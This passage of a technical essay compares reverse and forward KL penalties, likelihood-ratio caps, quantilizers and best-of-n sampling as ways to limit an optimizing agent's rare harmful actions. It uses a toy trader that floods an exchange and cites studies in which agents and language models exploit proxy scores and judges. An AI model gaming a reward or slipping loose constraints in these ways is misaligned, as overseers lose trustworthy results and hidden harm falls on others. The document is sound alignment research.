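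A's probability rises abruptly as its lead grows. With a lead of half β, A is only twice as likely as under the reference. With a lead of β its probability reaches 0.1 percent, and with 10β it reaches 90 percent. This happens because the term β·ρ/π is close to β while the agent takes A about as often as the reference does, but falls almost to zero once the agent takes A much more often. The only remaining limit on A is then the need to keep some probability on everything else. GX-Chen and colleagues show that under forward KL, even an action the reference never takes can receive probability if it scores high enough. In this example, such an action with a lead of G gets a share of 1 − β/G, which is half when G is 2β.

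A forward KL penalty limits rare harm in only one case, when β is larger than R, the range of possible scores. No likelihood ratio can then exceed β/(β − R), so the penalty also acts as a ratio cap. But to rely on this, a designer must know the highest score that any action could earn, including actions nobody has thought of.

The trader floods the exchange 58 percent of the time under a forward KL penalty with β = 1, compared with 10 percent under reverse KL. The same β isn't equally strict for both penalties, so it is fairer to compare them at the same flood rate. Forward KL needs a coefficient of about 2.4 to hold that rate to 10 percent, and the trader then earns an expected 1.83 percent a month, while under reverse KL it earns 2.34 percent. The forward KL penalty keeps the trader in the index fund 67 percent of the time, which reduces profit and does nothing to prevent a crash.

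Researchers who want stronger reasoning see this readiness to take up rare actions as a benefit. *SAGE* (2026) criticizes reverse KL because it leads a model to neglect correct lines of reasoning that the reference rarely produces. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) recommends forward KL because it lets a model reach high-scoring replies that are unlikely under the original model. This is good advice when the score reliably checks a mathematical answer. But if the score omits hidden costs, the same property lets the agent adopt a rare action that scores well because it does harm.

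A trained agent may fail to find such an action, since reinforcement learning rewards only what the agent tries. In the chess trial, training did not recover any winning move that the original network had given a probability below about 5 percent. This is some reassurance for short training runs, but less for an agent that makes millions of attempts or works out the best action by planning.

### How far each penalty resists collapse

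Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, study the opposite danger, a model losing all but one of its ways of solving problems. They treat a "strategy" as a group of solutions that training strengthens or weakens together. One of their theorems covers penalties based on KL or on Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL. For any ε above zero, the optimal policy gives the best strategy at least 1 − ε of the probability if that strategy's lead over the second best, divided by β, exceeds some finite threshold.

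*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) appears to claim the opposite, that a KL penalty prevents collapse because every action keeps some probability. Both claims are true, because a model that gives its second strategy a probability of 10^−43 has kept that probability above zero but has still collapsed for all practical purposes.

The theorem guarantees only that the threshold is finite, but the formulas above give its size when all the other strategies tie. If the best strategy starts with 50 percent of the probability, it needs a lead of 4.6β to reach 99 percent under reverse KL and 49.5β under forward KL. If it starts at one in a million, it needs 18.4β and 100β. The last stage of a collapse therefore requires a much larger lead under forward KL, even though a rare strategy needs a lead of only 2β to reach half of the probability. Huang and colleagues also saw accuracy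 fall abruptly late in training with both kinds of penalty, in two families of models.

### Rare safe actions and a floor on the ratio

Forward KL is less effective at keeping what the reference does when the designer sets a budget instead of a penalty. The guarantee of β/(β + gap) depends on how much score the agent gives up by asking. A budget has to work for any score, so its protection depends on how much forward KL the agent would add by no longer asking. Reducing an action's probability from a small reference value δ to a much smaller p adds only about δ·log(δ/p), which is tiny because of the factor δ.

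Suppose the reference stops to ask once in 1,000 times and the forward KL budget is a strict 0.01 nats. An agent that uses the whole budget to ask less often can reduce this to once in 60 million times. With a budget of 4.605 nats, it can effectively stop asking. Forward KL protects common behaviour much better. If the reference asks 10 percent of the time, a budget of 0.01 nats keeps the agent above 6 percent.

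*TMPO* (2026), which trains image-generating models, offers a guarantee based on Pinsker's inequality, which bounds total variation using KL. If forward KL is at most B, no outcome's probability can change by more than √(B/2). For B = 0.01, this limit is 7 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful for an action the reference takes 0.1 percent of the time.

A designer who wants to protect rare safe actions can require it directly, with a floor on the likelihood ratio:

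π(a) ≥ k·ρ(a) for every action a

With k = 0.5, an agent whose reference asks once in 1,000 times must ask at least once in 2,000. The floor also keeps forward KL to at most log(1/k), or 0.69 nats here, but a forward KL limit of that size doesn't guarantee the floor. An agent can meet the floor by copying the reference with probability k and choosing any action otherwise. A score-maximizing agent would then put the other half of its probability on the top-scoring action, even if it is harmful, so the floor needs to be combined with a cap.

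Under a ratio cap of 10 alone, the trader would flood the exchange 10 percent of the time, trade on price movements the other 90 percent and abandon the index fund. Adding a floor of 0.5 would make it hold the index fund at least 45 percent of the time. The best policy under both limits is to hold the index fund 45 percent of the time, trade on price movements 45 percent and flood the exchange 10 percent, which is the same policy that the reverse KL penalty produced with β = 1. The floor also applies to the reference's bad behavior, so the trader would have to flood the exchange at least 0.5 percent of the time.

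## The view that reverse KL is enough

The more rarely the reference policy takes an action, the more strongly a reverse KL penalty discourages the agent from taking it, so the designer does not have to list the dangerous actions in advance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a language model may raise its score but incurs a penalty for making unlikely replies more probable. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the objective of maximizing reward under this penalty to work on optimal control from 2005 and 2007, which researchers adopted for fine-tuning language models in 2019.

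### The best policy under a reverse KL penalty

The exponential formula that gave the trader's policy follows from balancing rates, as with forward KL. Moving a little probability onto action a changes E_π[U] − β·KL(π‖ρ) at the rate U(a) − β·log(π(a)/ρ(a)) − β. Making this rate the same for every action means that log(π(a)/ρ(a)) equals U(a)/β plus a constant, and taking exponentials gives

π*(a) = ρ(a) · exp(U(a)/β) / Z, where Z = E_ρ[exp(U/β)]

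*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reaches the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier. Substituting it back into the objective gives

E_π[U] − β·KL(π‖ρ) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy, so the agent does best by making the last divergence zero, which only π* does. For the trader with β = 1, the best policy scores 1.692 after the penalty, and copying the reference scores 1.237. The difference of 0.455 is the divergence between the two policies.

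### The formula as Bayesian updating

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats this formula as Bayes' rule. The reference is the prior, exp(U/β) is the evidence from the score, and π* is the posterior. For the trader, the prior odds of flooding the exchange rather than holding the index fund are 1 to 90. Flooding earns 3 points more than holding, which multiplies the odds by e³, or about 20, so the posterior odds are about 1 to 4.5. β sets how much the evidence counts, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that a strong penalty makes the update modest.

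To make the reading exact, Korbak and colleagues introduce a yes-or-no variable for whether a text is "optimal". The probability of "yes" is exp(U), so the score U can never be positive. A designer can ensure this by subtracting the highest score from every score, which doesn't change the best policy. The posterior is then the distribution of texts given that the answer is "yes". Training with the penalty searches for the closest distribution to this posterior that the network can represent.

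Their main concern is collapse, in which the best policy without a penalty puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text. This happens even if the score captures human preferences perfectly and training explores every possible text. They cite losses of fluency and variety in translation, summarization and dialogue. They credit the divergence for the success of the standard method because other methods that minimize a divergence without reinforcement learning avoid these losses.

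The Bayesian reading is less helpful when the score omits a harm. A score that doesn't account for market crashes provides no evidence against flooding the exchange, so the posterior guards against crashes no better than the score does. Korbak and colleagues also consider a chatbot that must never curse. Its designer can give every text with a curse word a likelihood of zero, which removes those texts and leaves the others in their original proportions. This works only if the designer can recognize the forbidden texts, which nobody can do for a harm that hasn't been written down. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that language models can exploit a reward model's errors, and that their view gives limited guidance on settings such as β.

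### What a rare action costs

If ρ(a) is zero, π*(a) is also zero, whatever the action's score, provided it is finite. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) gives the general condition that a policy has a finite penalized value only if it gives zero probability to every action that has zero probability under the reference. But as *From Approximation to Emergence* notes, language models usually give every next word some probability, although the probability of a whole text can be extremely small. In practice, the protection therefore depends on how quickly the penalty rises as an action becomes less likely under the reference.

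An agent that always takes action a incurs a penalty of β·log(1/ρ(a)). The penalty is 13.8β for an action to which the reference gives a one-in-a-million probability, and each further factor of ten in rarity adds 2.3β. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that over H steps the penalty lowers the best achievable value by at most β·H·log(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest probability that the reference gives to any available action. This limit counts against reverse KL as a safeguard, because a large enough gain in score will outweigh the penalty for any action to which the reference gives nonzero probability.

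The exponential formula also explains the leads quoted earlier for a rare action A. With reference probability δ and a lead of G over the other actions, which all tie,

p/(1 − p) = δ/(1 − δ) · exp(G/β)

and solving for the lead gives

G = β · log[p(1 − δ) / ((1 − p)δ)]

With δ = 10⁻⁶ and p = ½, the logarithm is log 999,999, or 13.8.

| Score lead of a one-in-a-million action | Its probability under the best policy |
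|---|---|
| 5β | 0.015% |
| 9.2β | 1% |
| 13.8β | 50% |
| 18.4β | 99% |

The penalty keeps the action rare while its lead is below about 9β. As the lead grows by another 9β, the agent goes from taking the action one time in a hundred to taking it almost always. Whether reverse KL is enough therefore depends largely on how big the lead can get relative to β.

### The ratio cap implied by a bounded score

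The best argument for reverse KL applies when the designer knows that all scores lie within a range R. Z is then at least exp(U_min/β), where U_min is the lowest score, so for every action

π*(a)/ρ(a) ≤ exp(R/β)

This is a ratio cap, and it limits the agent's expected hidden cost to exp(R/β) times the reference's. A reverse KL penalty implies such a cap for any β above zero, but a forward KL penalty does so only if β is larger than R. The trader's profits have a range of 3, so with β = 1 the cap is 20, and the actual ratio for flooding the exchange is 10. If the profit from flooding rises to 14 percent, the range becomes 13 and the cap rises to about 442,000. A cap that high is useless here, because the reference floods the exchange 1 percent of the time and the ratio therefore can't exceed 100 anyway.

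The next table assumes a range of 1. The last column gives the probability of a one-in-a-million event when that event earns the top score and everything else earns the lowest.

| β | Implied ratio cap | Largest probability of the event |
|---|---|---|
| 0.217 | 100 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 2.2% |
| 0.04 | 7.2 × 10¹⁰ | more than 99.99% |
| 0.001 | about 10⁴³⁴ | almost 100% |

A designer can calculate this cap in advance when the score only marks answers right or wrong, as in *SAGE*, because the range is then exactly 1. With a trained reward model, the highest score may be unknown, and if the score has no upper limit, as when it is heavy-tailed, there is no cap. The coefficients are also usually small. GX-Chen and colleagues called 0.001 a common value, which makes the cap too high to have any practical effect.

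### The comparison with total variation

*RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* argues that other measures behave much worse than KL. Under total variation, for example, probability increases only for actions that are optimal for the proxy score (Theorem 2).

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best policy within the budget makes a suboptimal action more likely than the reference policy does. Moving a little of that action's probability to an optimal action gives a policy that scores higher. The new policy is still within the budget, because lowering a probability that was above its reference value reduces total variation by at least as much as raising the other probability can increase it. So the original policy was not the best.

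With a total variation budget of 0.45, the trader moves 45 percentage points of probability from the index fund to flooding the exchange. It still trades on price movements 9 percent of the time. Its expected profit is 2.59 percent, compared with 2.34 percent under reverse KL with β = 1, and its expected harm is 46, compared with 10. This happens even though the reference perfectly describes ordinary traders. Designers add such a constraint because they fear that optimal behaviour is bad, so a measure that makes only optimal actions more likely is a poor choice.

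Reverse KL raises the probability of more actions. An action becomes more likely whenever its score exceeds β·log Z, which is 1.69 for the trader, so trading on price movements also becomes more likely. But the highest-scoring action still has the largest ratio, and if that action is the harmful one, reverse KL only slows the agent's move towards it.

The paper's remark that unlikely bad outcomes remain "very unlikely" under a KL constraint holds only if the budget is small or the outcome is extremely rare. A budget of 10 nats, the smaller of the two in the paper's experiments, keeps an event below 1 percent only if the reference produces it no more than about once in 10⁴³⁷ times. A single long text can be that improbable, and the one Kwa and colleagues found was even less likely. But many different texts can usually lead to a harmful outcome, and their combined probability is much higher.

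The remark holds more easily under a penalty, provided the score is bounded. Keeping an event of reference probability δ below probability p requires β to be at least about R/log(p/δ). For a one-in-a-million event and a limit of 0.01 percent, this is 0.22R. If the reference makes the event a million times rarer, the logarithm lets the designer reduce β only about fourfold, to 0.054R.

The paper's experiments illustrate the difficulty of choosing β. A language model played a teacher and earned up to 1 point for each reply from a simulated student, depending on how positive the reply sounded. The researchers first tried a fixed penalty on each word. Once the agent had found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty was too small to matter, and when they raised it enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything useful. They switched to a budget for the whole conversation. (Their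 main criticism of KL concerns a different problem, references that a model has learned by imitation.)

### Whether the agent settles on one action

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, objects to all algorithms that combine optimization with imitation by choosing a single action to maximize a weighted sum of the two objectives. On a continuum of actions, such as every possible price for an order, the reference gives each exact action a probability of zero. An agent that always picks one of them therefore has an infinite likelihood ratio there, and no limit applies to its hidden loss.

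The objection is correct for an agent that receives a bonus for choosing actions that are probable under the reference policy. Such an agent maximizes E_π[U + β·log ρ]. This objective averages fixed action values, so no policy can beat always taking the action with the highest value. With β = 0.3, flooding the exchange is worth 2.62 to the trader, trading on price movements 2.58 and holding the index fund 0.97, so the trader floods the exchange every month.

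A reverse KL penalty includes a further term, the policy's entropy H(π), which is the average of −log π and measures how random the policy is:

E_π[U] − β·KL(π‖ρ) = E_π[U + β·log ρ] + β·H(π)

*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) shows that the entropy term makes the objective strictly concave, so there is exactly one best policy. This is the exponential policy, which gives some probability to everything the reference does. With β = 0.3, the trader now floods the exchange 53 percent of the time, which is still a lot, but the agent has not settled on one action. If the actions formed a continuum, it could not settle on one, because putting all the probability on a single point would make reverse KL infinite. If the scores also have a range of R, the agent's hidden loss is at most exp(R/β) times the reference's, which is the same kind of guarantee that Carey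 accepts for quantilizers.

The training code for the two agents can differ by a single term. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the penalty on each word as β·(log π − log ρ). Leaving out log π would create the agent that Carey criticizes.

An operator can also bring the problem back after training by always taking the policy's most probable action instead of sampling from it. Since log π* equals U/β + log ρ minus a constant, the most probable action is the one with the highest U + β·log ρ. The agent with the bonus would choose the same action, so with β = 0.3 the trader would again flood the exchange every month.

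### Reverse KL in language-model training

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) stated that all cutting-edge language models were trained with a KL penalty. This claim was too broad by 2026. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the penalty as a common reference point but no longer the only practical method, and cites two large training projects that succeeded without it.

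How strongly developers apply the penalty depends partly on where the score comes from. They usually keep it when the score comes from a model of human preferences. The usual reason, given in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, is that a language model may otherwise exploit that model's errors. Developers more often weaken or remove the penalty when the score checks whether an answer is correct. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report on a large open model, keeps a KL term in the training objective but says that a weak penalty, or none, can improve results in mathematics. Smaller projects vary as much. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to help with peer review, uses a coefficient of 0.1. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains a model to reason with software tools, includes the penalty in its formula but sets the coefficient to zero.

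Some reasons for dropping the KL constraint have nothing to do with safety. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which presents a model for science and mathematics problems, removed it because the two graphics processors used did not have enough memory for both the model and its reference. Other researchers find that the constraint slows learning. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore makes it depend on whether the model's responses are correct, so that it interferes less with new learning.

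Without the penalty, nothing in the objective refers to the original model. Developers usually keep clipping, which discourages any one update from changing a word's probability by more than a set factor. But clipping compares the model with a recent version of itself, so changes can compound over many updates. A hundred updates that each raise a tiny probability by 20 percent multiply it by about 83 million.

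Two other modifications keep the penalty but change the reference. *SAGE* multiplies the reference by a "guide function" q, which is larger for replies that the model has explored less, and the best policy becomes proportional to q·ρ·exp(U/β). This is meant to make rare correct solutions reachable, but a larger q also reduces the penalty on rare harmful replies. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) periodically replaces the reference with the current model and finds that this works better than simply lowering β. If each round of training reaches its best policy, the policy after i rounds is the best policy for the original reference with a coefficient of β/i. With β = 0.1 and a score range of 1, the implied likelihood-ratio cap rises from about 22,000 after one round to about 485 million after two.

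Researchers disagree about how much the penalty helps against *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. *SAGE* warns that weakening the penalty often leads to reward hacking or unstable training. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that when rewards were sparse, GRPO failed without a KL term, and its errors increased during training. But the reference in that experiment was a recent snapshot of the model, so the result concerns stability, not closeness to a trusted policy.

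*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested reward hacking more directly. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, to score well with another model acting as judge, and then had a stronger judge assess the results. They tried KL coefficients of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, as well as no penalty. All the trained models exploited the first judge to a similar degree. This is evidence against relying on reverse KL at the strengths developers commonly use. The penalty may have failed because the caps it implied were so loose. Even if the judge's scores covered a range of only 1, the largest coefficient would allow a likelihood ratio of up to about 22,000.

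A much larger coefficient can prevent the model from improving. *ARMOR* (2026) continued training a model from the point where over-optimization had begun, and found that a strong reverse KL penalty kept training stable only by holding the model so close to the reference that it stopped improving. One of the coefficients that had this effect was 1.0, which would imply a ratio cap of 2.7 for a score range of 1. The cap of 100 needs a coefficient of about 0.22, which is between 1.0 and the 0.1 that failed to stop reward hacking.

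## The view that the likelihood ratio should be capped

A reverse KL penalty implies a cap on the likelihood ratio only when the score has a known range, and with common coefficients that cap is too high to help. A designer can instead impose the cap π(a) ≤ ρ(a)/q directly. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer is the agent that scores best under this cap. The main argument for the cap is that it limits every possible hidden harm at once, including harms nobody has thought of.

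For the trader, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 is the same policy as the earlier one with a ratio cap of 10. It floods the exchange 10 percent of the time and otherwise trades on price movements. The quantilizer floods 20 percent of the time with q = 0.05 and every month with q = 0.01, and it copies the reference policy with q = 1.

### From unknown costs to a cap

Taylor starts from the designer's ignorance of the hidden cost. She requires that for every cost function c that is never negative,

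E_π[c] ≤ E_ρ[c]/q

In MIRI's examples, a 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times the reference's, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times. The requirement that expected cost stay within a fixed multiple of the reference's covers infinitely many cost functions, but it is equivalent to capping the likelihood ratio at that multiple.

The cap implies the requirement. If π(a) ≤ ρ(a)/q for every action, multiplying both sides by c(a) and summing over all actions gives the inequality above.

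For the other direction, suppose that a policy meets the requirement but exceeds the cap on some action a*, so that π(a*) > ρ(a*)/q. Consider a cost function that equals 1/ρ(a*) on that action and zero everywhere else. The reference's expected cost is then ρ(a*) · 1/ρ(a*) = 1. The agent's is π(a*)/ρ(a*), which is more than 1/q. This contradicts the requirement, so no such action can exist. (If the reference never takes a*, any cost placed on it gives the reference an expected cost of zero and the agent a positive one.)

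The trading example has exactly this kind of cost function, because all the harm is in the order flood, at 1/0.01 = 100 units.

The equivalence is a strong argument against relying on any average divergence. A policy can have a tiny reverse KL and still exceed the cap on one action, and then under some cost function it is more than 1/q times as harmful as the reference. But the argument depends on requiring the guarantee for every cost function, including one that penalizes only holding the index fund, which no designer worries about. Someone who knows more about where the harm could be may reasonably accept a weaker guarantee in return for a better score.

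### The best score under the cap

If a policy within the cap gives some probability to an action b while a higher-scoring action a is below its limit of ρ(a)/q, moving a little probability from b to a raises the policy's expected score without breaking the cap. The best policy under the cap is therefore the quantilizer, which fills the highest-scoring action to its limit, then the next, and so on until it has used up all the probability.

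A quantilizer can earn much more than a reverse KL policy with the same expected harm. With β = 1, the reverse KL penalty gave the trader an expected profit of 2.34 percent and an expected harm of 10. The 0.1-quantilizer floods the exchange equally often, so its expected harm is also 10, but its expected profit is 3.37 percent. The reverse KL policy earns less because it holds the index fund 45 percent of the time, which doesn't make a crash any less likely.

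The same reasoning gives the exact worst case for a known cost function. To find the most harmful policy within the cap, we rank the actions by hidden cost instead of score and give each one as much probability as the cap allows, starting with the costliest, until the probabilities sum to one. This policy's expected cost is the average cost over the worst fraction q of the reference distribution, which risk managers call the expected shortfall. A quantilizer reaches this worst case if the highest-scoring actions are also the most harmful.

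For the trader with q = 0.1, the worst tenth of the reference's probability is 1 percent flooding, which does 100 units of harm, and 9 percent harmless actions, so the average harm is 10. That is 1/q times the reference's expected harm of 1. The factor of 1/q overstates the danger when harm is more evenly spread. If every action did 1 unit of harm, the worst tenth would average 1, and the cap would not let the agent do more harm than the reference. If the score and the hidden harm are unrelated, the quantilizer's expected harm also equals the reference's, for any q.

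### Hidden benefits as well as hidden costs

Taylor's guarantee covers only harm, but a reference policy may also do good that the score ignores. Carey allows for both in what he calls a robust reward problem. The agent's true performance is U + I, where the hidden reward I can be positive or negative. The designer knows only that the reference's average hidden reward is at least −k. Carey therefore judges each policy by its performance under the worst hidden reward consistent with that bound. Which policy has the best guarantee depends on how large the hidden benefits and harms can be.

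| Hidden reward | Policy with the best guarantee | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of at most m, unlimited harm | Quantilizer | E_π[U] − k/q − m(1 − q)/q |
| Unlimited benefits, harm of at most m | Maximizing U or copying the reference, whichever guarantees more | max U − m, or E_ρ[U] − k |
| Unlimited benefits and unlimited harm | Copying the reference | E_ρ[U] − k |

Hidden benefits weaken the quantilizer's guarantee because they can offset harm in the reference's average. Suppose k = 1, q = 0.1 and no action has a hidden benefit above 5. The reference could gain 5 from nine tenths of its behaviour and lose 55 from the rest, for an average loss of 1. A quantilizer that chose only from the harmful tenth would lose 55, whereas without hidden benefits it could lose at most 10 on average.

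When harm has a limit but benefits don't, the quantilizer has two disadvantages. It may lose any benefits of the reference policy, because it abandons most of what the reference does, and it scores lower than a maximizer. With a maximum harm of 2, the trader's 0.1-quantilizer guarantees 3.37 − 2 = 1.37, while flooding every month guarantees 4 − 2 = 2.

If there is no limit on how much harm or good an action can do, any departure from the reference policy can be arbitrarily bad. An agent that departs from the reference must take some action more often than the reference does and another less often. If the first action does enormous harm and the second does enough good to offset it in the reference's average, the agent's loss has no limit.

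A designer can avoid part of this problem by estimating the reference's hidden harm without subtracting its hidden benefits. If that harm averages at most k under the reference, the cap limits the agent's average harm to k/q, however large the benefits are. The agent may still stop doing beneficial things that the reference does, as when a quantilizer never asks permission because asking scores badly. Preventing that requires a floor on the ratio, like the one described for forward KL.

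### How small q should be

When the hidden reward is never positive, a quantilizer guarantees E_π[U] − k/q. Reducing q raises the score but also raises the possible harm, and the best choice depends on k. For the trader, the guarantee is

- 1 + (0.237 − k)/q when q is between 0.1 and 1
- 3.3 + (0.007 − k)/q when q is between 0.01 and 0.1.

If k is above 0.237, the guarantee falls as soon as q drops below 1, so the designer should copy the reference. If k is between 0.007 and 0.237, the best choice is q = 0.1. If k is below 0.007, flooding the exchange every month gives the best guarantee.

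In the example, k is 1, so the trader should just copy ordinary traders. A quantilizer is worth using only when some fairly common actions score much better than average and the reference does little hidden harm. The designer also has to estimate k for a cost function they cannot write down, and an operator can always get a slightly better score by making q slightly smaller.

### Carey's experiments

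Carey tested quantilizers in 2019 on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy score that an agent can exploit. Each quantilizer was a neural network that imitated only the human demonstrations with the highest proxy scores. He compared the quantilizers with an agent that imitated all the demonstrations and a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy.

| Task | Human demonstrations | Proxy score | True performance | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
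|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | Reaching the finish quickly | Somewhat worse |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Time plus distance travelled | Much better at q = 0.01, otherwise similar |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Somewhat worse |

The maximizing agents exploited the proxy in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the hopping robot leaned forward until it fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely. The quantilizers had better true performance than the maximizers in every task, including the two where theory did not guarantee it.

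Quantilizers did much less well against imitation. According to the paper's abstract, quantilization outperforms the baselines, but imitation was slightly ahead in two of the three tasks. One of these was Video Pinball, the only task where the theory favoured quantilizing, because the hidden reward had an upper limit.

Carey suggests two reasons for the gap between theory and practice. The quantilizers had only a sample of human behaviour instead of the full distribution, and the networks imitated the selected demonstrations imperfectly. The samples were certainly small. At q = 0.01, the smallest value in the paper's figure, the 380 pinball games leave only about four to learn from. (The text of the paper gives a different range of q, from 0.125 to 0.5.)

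The one success is also weak evidence for the cap itself. In the Hopper task, the agents took the average of the movements that the network predicted for each joint, instead of sampling one. An average of two human movements may be something that no human ever did, so nothing limited the likelihood ratio. The experiment shows that imitating the best demonstrations can work better than imitating all of them, but it didn't test whether a cap prevents rare harm.

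### Obtaining a cap by sampling

A designer who can sample from the reference can build a quantilizer without training anything. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes rewind-and-repeat, a procedure that draws responses from a language model until one reaches a set score. If the reference reaches that score with probability q, the result is exactly a q-quantilizer. The procedure needs 1/q draws on average, or 100 for q = 0.01.

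The difficulty is that a fixed score threshold gives a different q in each situation. If someone sets the threshold at 4 percent profit, the trader redraws until it floods the exchange, which gives a likelihood ratio of 100. Beirami and colleagues show how to monitor this. If the agent stops at draw number M, the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) equals, on average, the policy's reverse KL. Because a quantilizer has the same Rényi divergence at every order, this sum also estimates the logarithm of its largest ratio.

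Limiting the number of draws gives a guaranteed cap. To output an action a after n draws, the agent must have drawn a at least once, and the probability of this is at most n·ρ(a). Hence

π(a) ≤ n · ρ(a)

*What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (2026) points out that this holds for any rule that picks one of the draws. The selector can be a flawed reward model or even a malicious person, and the designer doesn't have to know any of the probabilities.

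The most common such rule is *best-of-n*, which draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Let F(a) be the probability that a single draw from the reference scores no higher than a. If ties are negligible, the ratio is n·F(a)^(n−1), as *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives. It reaches n only for the very best actions. The logarithm of the ratio is log n + (n − 1)·log F(a), and since log F averages −1/n over the actions that best-of-n selects, the reverse KL is

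log n − (n − 1)/n

Beirami and colleagues show that this formula, which many papers treat as exact, is in general only an upper limit. If a model has two equally likely answers, best-of-n can at most double the probability of the better one, so reverse KL never exceeds log 2, however large n is. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that the formula is exact when scores vary continuously and each response has its own score. It also derives the corresponding limits for other divergences. The table uses these limits for best-of-100.

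| Measure | 1% quantilizer | Best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest likelihood ratio | 100 | 100 |
| Reverse KL | 4.605 nats | 3.615 nats |
| Chi-squared divergence | 99 | 49.3 |
| Forward KL | Infinite | 94.4 nats |
| Chance of outscoring a new draw from the reference | 99.5% | 99.0% |

Under the same cap, the quantilizer scores slightly better, as Taylor's theorem on quantilizers guarantees. But Beirami and colleagues prefer best-of-n, because they compare policies with the same reverse KL. At a reverse KL of 3.615 nats, a quantilizer has q = 0.027 and outscores a new draw only 98.7 percent of the time. The ranking of the two methods therefore depends on whether the designer measures closeness by the maximum likelihood ratio or by reverse KL.

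A designer can also get most of the quantilizer's advantage by drawing 1,000 candidates from the reference policy and choosing at random among the best ten. Each of the 1,000 candidates is chosen with probability at most one in ten, so the largest ratio is still 100, and the agent outscores a new draw about 99.45 percent of the time.

When q is small, sampling takes many draws per decision, about a million for a cap of a million. It also requires a reference that the designer trusts. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) relaxes this requirement by drawing from several models without knowing which are safe. The method accepts or rejects each candidate by comparing the models' probabilities for it, and its risk stays comparable with that of the safest few models. If it accepts nothing within a set number of rounds, it gives no answer. Allowing fewer rounds makes the output safer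 but refusals more common.

### Why the largest ratio of a trained network is hard to check

Developers usually want a trained network that produces good actions directly, but a contributor to the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought considers how to train a quantilizer an open problem. Developers can estimate reverse KL from a sample of the agent's outputs because it is an average over them, but the largest likelihood ratio depends on a single output, which the sample may not contain.

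Suppose a network produces some text once in 100,000 replies and the reference would produce it once in a trillion. The likelihood ratio is 10 million, but the text adds only 0.00016 nats to reverse KL, and a check of 1,000 replies has a 99 percent chance of missing it.

Training a network to imitate a quantilizer doesn't solve the problem. A perfect 1% quantilizer gives a one-in-a-million event a probability of at most 0.01%. A network within 0.01 nats of that quantilizer in reverse KL could still produce the event 0.38% of the time, 38 times as often as the cap allows.

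Copyright researchers face the same difficulty. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) compares a model with a "safe" model that never saw a particular copyrighted work. If the max-divergence between them is at most k bits, the model can reproduce the work at most 2^k times as often as the safe model would by chance. A limit of 6.6 bits caps the ratio at about 100. But *Randomization Techniques to Mitigate the Risk of Copyright Infringement* (2024) notes that this bound depends on the model and is "hard to calculate or estimate in practice".

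One way to enforce a cap is to check each output as the model produces it. The CP-κ algorithm draws an output from the trained model and divides its probability under that model by its probability under the safe model. If the ratio is above a threshold, the algorithm rejects the output and draws again. Rejection makes the remaining outputs more likely, so the final cap is the threshold divided by the share of draws that pass. If the threshold is 50 and half the draws pass, no ratio exceeds 100.

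This works poorly for a network that has moved far from its reference. At a reverse KL of 10 nats, the geometric mean of the ratios is about 22,000, so a threshold of 50 would probably reject most outputs. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* reports that CP-κ, with only one safe model to compare with, does worse than best-of-64 wherever the two provide the same guarantee for a whole output. For caps of this size, selecting from samples drawn from the reference is simpler and more effective.

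### Whether a quantilizer is a maximizer in disguise

Some critics argue that a quantilizer is little different from a perfect maximizer that can send only a short message. In a long list of random draws from the reference, roughly one in every 1/q is in the top fraction q. A maximizer could therefore find a draw at least that good and identify it by its position in the list, using about log₂(1/q) bits, or 6.6 bits for q = 0.01. The critics add that safety researchers already doubt that restricting a powerful system's output to a few bits would make it safe, and conclude that quantilizing would not either.

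The comparison is accurate, but it supports the cap as much as it undermines it. By the limit derived above, a maximizer that can only pick one of 100 draws from the reference can't make any event more than 100 times as likely as it is under the reference. The short message is dangerous if its sender can choose what the bits mean, for example by using them to name a harmful computer program. A quantilizer would be equally dangerous only if the reference gave that program a substantial probability, which a reference based on ordinary human behaviour doesn't.

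The objection is stronger when q is very small. At q = 10⁻⁶, the agent has 20 bits of choice, which is enough to take a one-in-a-million action every time.

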